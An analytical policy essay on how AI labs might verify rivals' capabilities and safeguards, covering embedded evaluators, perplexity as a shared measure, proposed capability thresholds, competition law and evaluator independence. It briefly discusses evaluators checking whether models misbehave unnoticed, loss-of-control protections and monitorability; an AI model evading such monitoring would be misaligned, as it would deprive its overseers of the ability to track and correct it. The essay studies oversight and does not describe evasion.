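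Most of this work doesn't address what a rival would need to know to apply a capability threshold. Apollo, Transluce and METR's team at OpenAI are studying whether models misbehave and whether OpenAI would notice. Their findings could show a good deal about OpenAI's protections against loss of control, but are unlikely to show whether its next model can guide a novice through making a virus or how often a jailbreak would succeed. SecureBio's review of Anthropic comes much closer to addressing that kind of question, but SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

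The findings may also reach competitors too late. Evaluators who watch a training run can spot a dangerous ability months before release, but a competitor learns of it only when the evaluators publish. Apollo's six-person team will work at OpenAI for four months, until mid-March 2027, and OpenAI's pilot doesn't seem to have produced a report by early December.

Working inside a company also doesn't guarantee a thorough check. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

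### Outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's policy requires outside review of its Risk Reports only in narrow circumstances. In practice, METR had reviewed several reports in the year before it got wider access, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). SecureBio had also published a trial review of an earlier report.

A reviewer with good access could tell competitors whether Anthropic's account of its own model is accurate. The reviewer could also check Anthropic's reasoning in any comparison with rivals that the report contains. But a reviewer who had seen only Anthropic's files might not notice if Anthropic had wrongly concluded from public documents that OpenAI's safeguards were weak.

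METR is unusual in having agreements with both companies, so in principle it could compare them directly, which neither company can do itself. But Anthropic keeps its architecture from the evaluators because they may also work for competitors. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, METR's team is cut off even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. A direct comparison would therefore probably need both companies' consent.

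### Perplexity as a shared measure

OpenAI's own proposal relies on perplexity, a number that every lab could publish and that measures how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for comparing models by perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI released on 22 November. Eight days later, the company proposed in a post that shared capability thresholds be based on perplexity alongside other evaluations.

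A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, or fragment of text. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that, a kind of average, is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of this average, so here it is 4. This means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

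Labs usually report the natural logarithm of this number, which is 1.39 for a perplexity of 4. The table gives the log-perplexities Pachocki published and the perplexities they correspond to, assuming he used natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
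| A later, unnamed model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further "transformative capabilities", not yet known |

Pachocki argues that benchmarks become useless as models improve, while perplexity has stayed informative since GPT-2. New abilities mostly come from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text, and perplexity tracks progress at that stage. He also notes that the measure works no matter how much of the research AI has done. That would be useful to outsiders, who can't easily tell whether automation is speeding up a rival's work.

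A lab can also measure perplexity early, during pretraining, before it has trained the model to use tools or reason at length. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph includes an internal model beyond GPT-6.2. Competitors therefore learned something about a model that had no model card and that they could not have tested.

### Comparing perplexity across labs

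OpenAI's numbers come from its private codebase, so no other lab can run the same test. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), outsiders can't verify the numbers either. A competitor's model might also predict OpenAI's code badly just because it had never encountered the company's habits and in-house tools.

Labs also split text into tokens differently, which alone can change the result. Suppose two models give a 1,000-character passage the same probability, and the negative logarithm of that probability is 200. Lab A splits the passage into 250 tokens, so its model's log-perplexity is 200/250, or 0.80. Lab B splits it into 200 tokens and gets 1.00. The models predict the passage equally well, but the gap between their scores is about as large as that between GPT-3.5 and the models that OpenAI credits with transformative abilities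 in cybersecurity.

Dividing by characters instead of tokens would fix this, since both models would then score 0.2. But a model would still have an advantage on public text that was in its training data, and a lab would probably have one on its own private text. An independent body could write or collect new text and run every lab's model on it. For closed models, the body would need the probabilities that a freshly pretrained model gives to each token, which an ordinary account doesn't provide.

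Pachocki acknowledges the difficulty but thinks labs can find "transferable ways" to compare models if they agree to be open. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief doesn't consider labs' scores directly comparable. A rival can currently use OpenAI's figures to see how quickly OpenAI is improving by its own measure, but not to tell which company is ahead.

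### Perplexity and dangerous abilities

Even a perfectly comparable score would be a poor test of whether a model had crossed a threshold. Pachocki admits that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which perplexity, and that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's graph, although they came out almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and reasoning. During the same period, OpenAI began treating models as High in biology. A threshold based only on perplexity would have treated GPT-5.2 much like GPT-4 and seriously underestimated it.

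A competitor could also overestimate a model's dangerous knowledge. A lab could remove hazardous biology from the training data without much effect on how well the model predicts computer code. A competitor who saw only that score might assume that the model knew as much about viruses as others with similar scores.

The graph may also be less reliable than it looks. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI didn't correct for a change in how its models split text when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

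Perplexity is more useful as an early warning. If a rival's score improved sharply, a lab would have reason to test its own defences and ask an outside evaluator to look for particular dangerous abilities. The improvement would not justify lowering the lab's own safeguards, because the score contains no information about the rival's safeguards.

### Shared limits and proposed laws

OpenAI's second post proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and these limits could rise as safety techniques improve. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can keep track of what a model is doing, because keeping track has become harder as models have improved.

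An agreement like this would give rivals a shared definition of when a model has crossed a limit, which they lack today. It would also require labs to provide evidence of safeguards before making a more capable model, so competitors might not have to investigate afterwards. However, OpenAI has not proposed a figure for the first limit. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Pachocki's plan doesn't specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. The later post names monitorability but leaves enforcement and the role of governments open.

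In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published a few hours before OpenAI's second post, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent fully automated self-improvement and pace the development of leading models more generally. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, stresses that Amodei means these measures as a minimum and that he opposes a broad national override of state laws.

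Amodei's plan would reveal more about rivals because auditors and evaluators would examine each company's models and practices, while OpenAI's plan relies more on a shared number. Amodei would limit how fast AI improves itself, whereas OpenAI would set thresholds for how capable it becomes. A speed limit would be harder to check from outside, for the same reason that Anthropic's threshold for automated research is hard to apply to a competitor. Checking it would depend heavily on evaluators with access to internal records.

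OpenAI and Anthropic have both acted without waiting for an agreement. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining new advanced models by six weeks. Neither knew whether its competitors would do the same.

### Trade secrets and competition law

Companies often want to hide the details that matter most for judging their models. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic later became more open in its negotiations. An evaluator could avoid some of these disputes by publishing only whether a model had crossed a defined threshold and whether its safeguards met a defined standard. Competitors would then have to trust the evaluator's judgement.

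Competition law may be a bigger obstacle to shared limits. It generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and an agreement to stop training at a certain capability could look like such a restriction. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. If an independent body collected the measurements, companies would exchange less sensitive information, but they would still be agreeing to hold back. A law that imposed the limit on everyone would avoid the problem, which is an advantage of Amodei's second proposal over a voluntary pact.

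### Who chooses the evaluators

Bank supervisors work for a public authority, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and could decline to renew an arrangement with one that embarrassed them. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison with banking is imperfect. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, noting that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

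The evaluators' independence varies. METR takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Faculty, another of Anthropic's evaluators, is Accenture's AI business. The same article says Anthropic and Accenture agreed to commit at least a billion dollars each to developing new safeguards. Goodfire's main audience at OpenAI is the company's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work.

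A rival should therefore give much more weight to METR's findings at Anthropic, which Anthropic can't veto, than to findings that a company had to approve. An approved finding can still be informative if it is unfavourable to the company.

### Developers who stay out

None of these arrangements binds a developer that refuses to join. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Chinese developers may well see little reason to admit American evaluators.

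This matters less for open-weight models, which CAISI and AISI can test without the developer's permission once the weights are released. The gap is a closed model whose developer won't cooperate. If that developer were as advanced as the leading labs, one such model could be enough to block Anthropic's commitment to match its competitors' safety measures, however good the reports on OpenAI and Google were.

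### Whether openness speeds up the race

Pachocki wrote that publishing perplexity gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". The published figures show steep improvement in 2026, and a company that thought it was level with OpenAI might speed up in response. In models of technology races, knowing where rivals stand can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending partly on how much a lead is worth.

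Evidence about safeguards seems less likely to have this effect. If METR reported that OpenAI's monitoring was excellent, a competitor would learn little about how close OpenAI was to its next breakthrough, and would lose an excuse for weak monitoring of its own. Companies could therefore publish a lot about their safeguards while disclosing only which agreed capability thresholds their models had crossed.

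But some commitments depend on knowing how capable rivals are. Anthropic's promise to delay if it has a lead doesn't apply when rivals disclose too little for the company to establish that lead.
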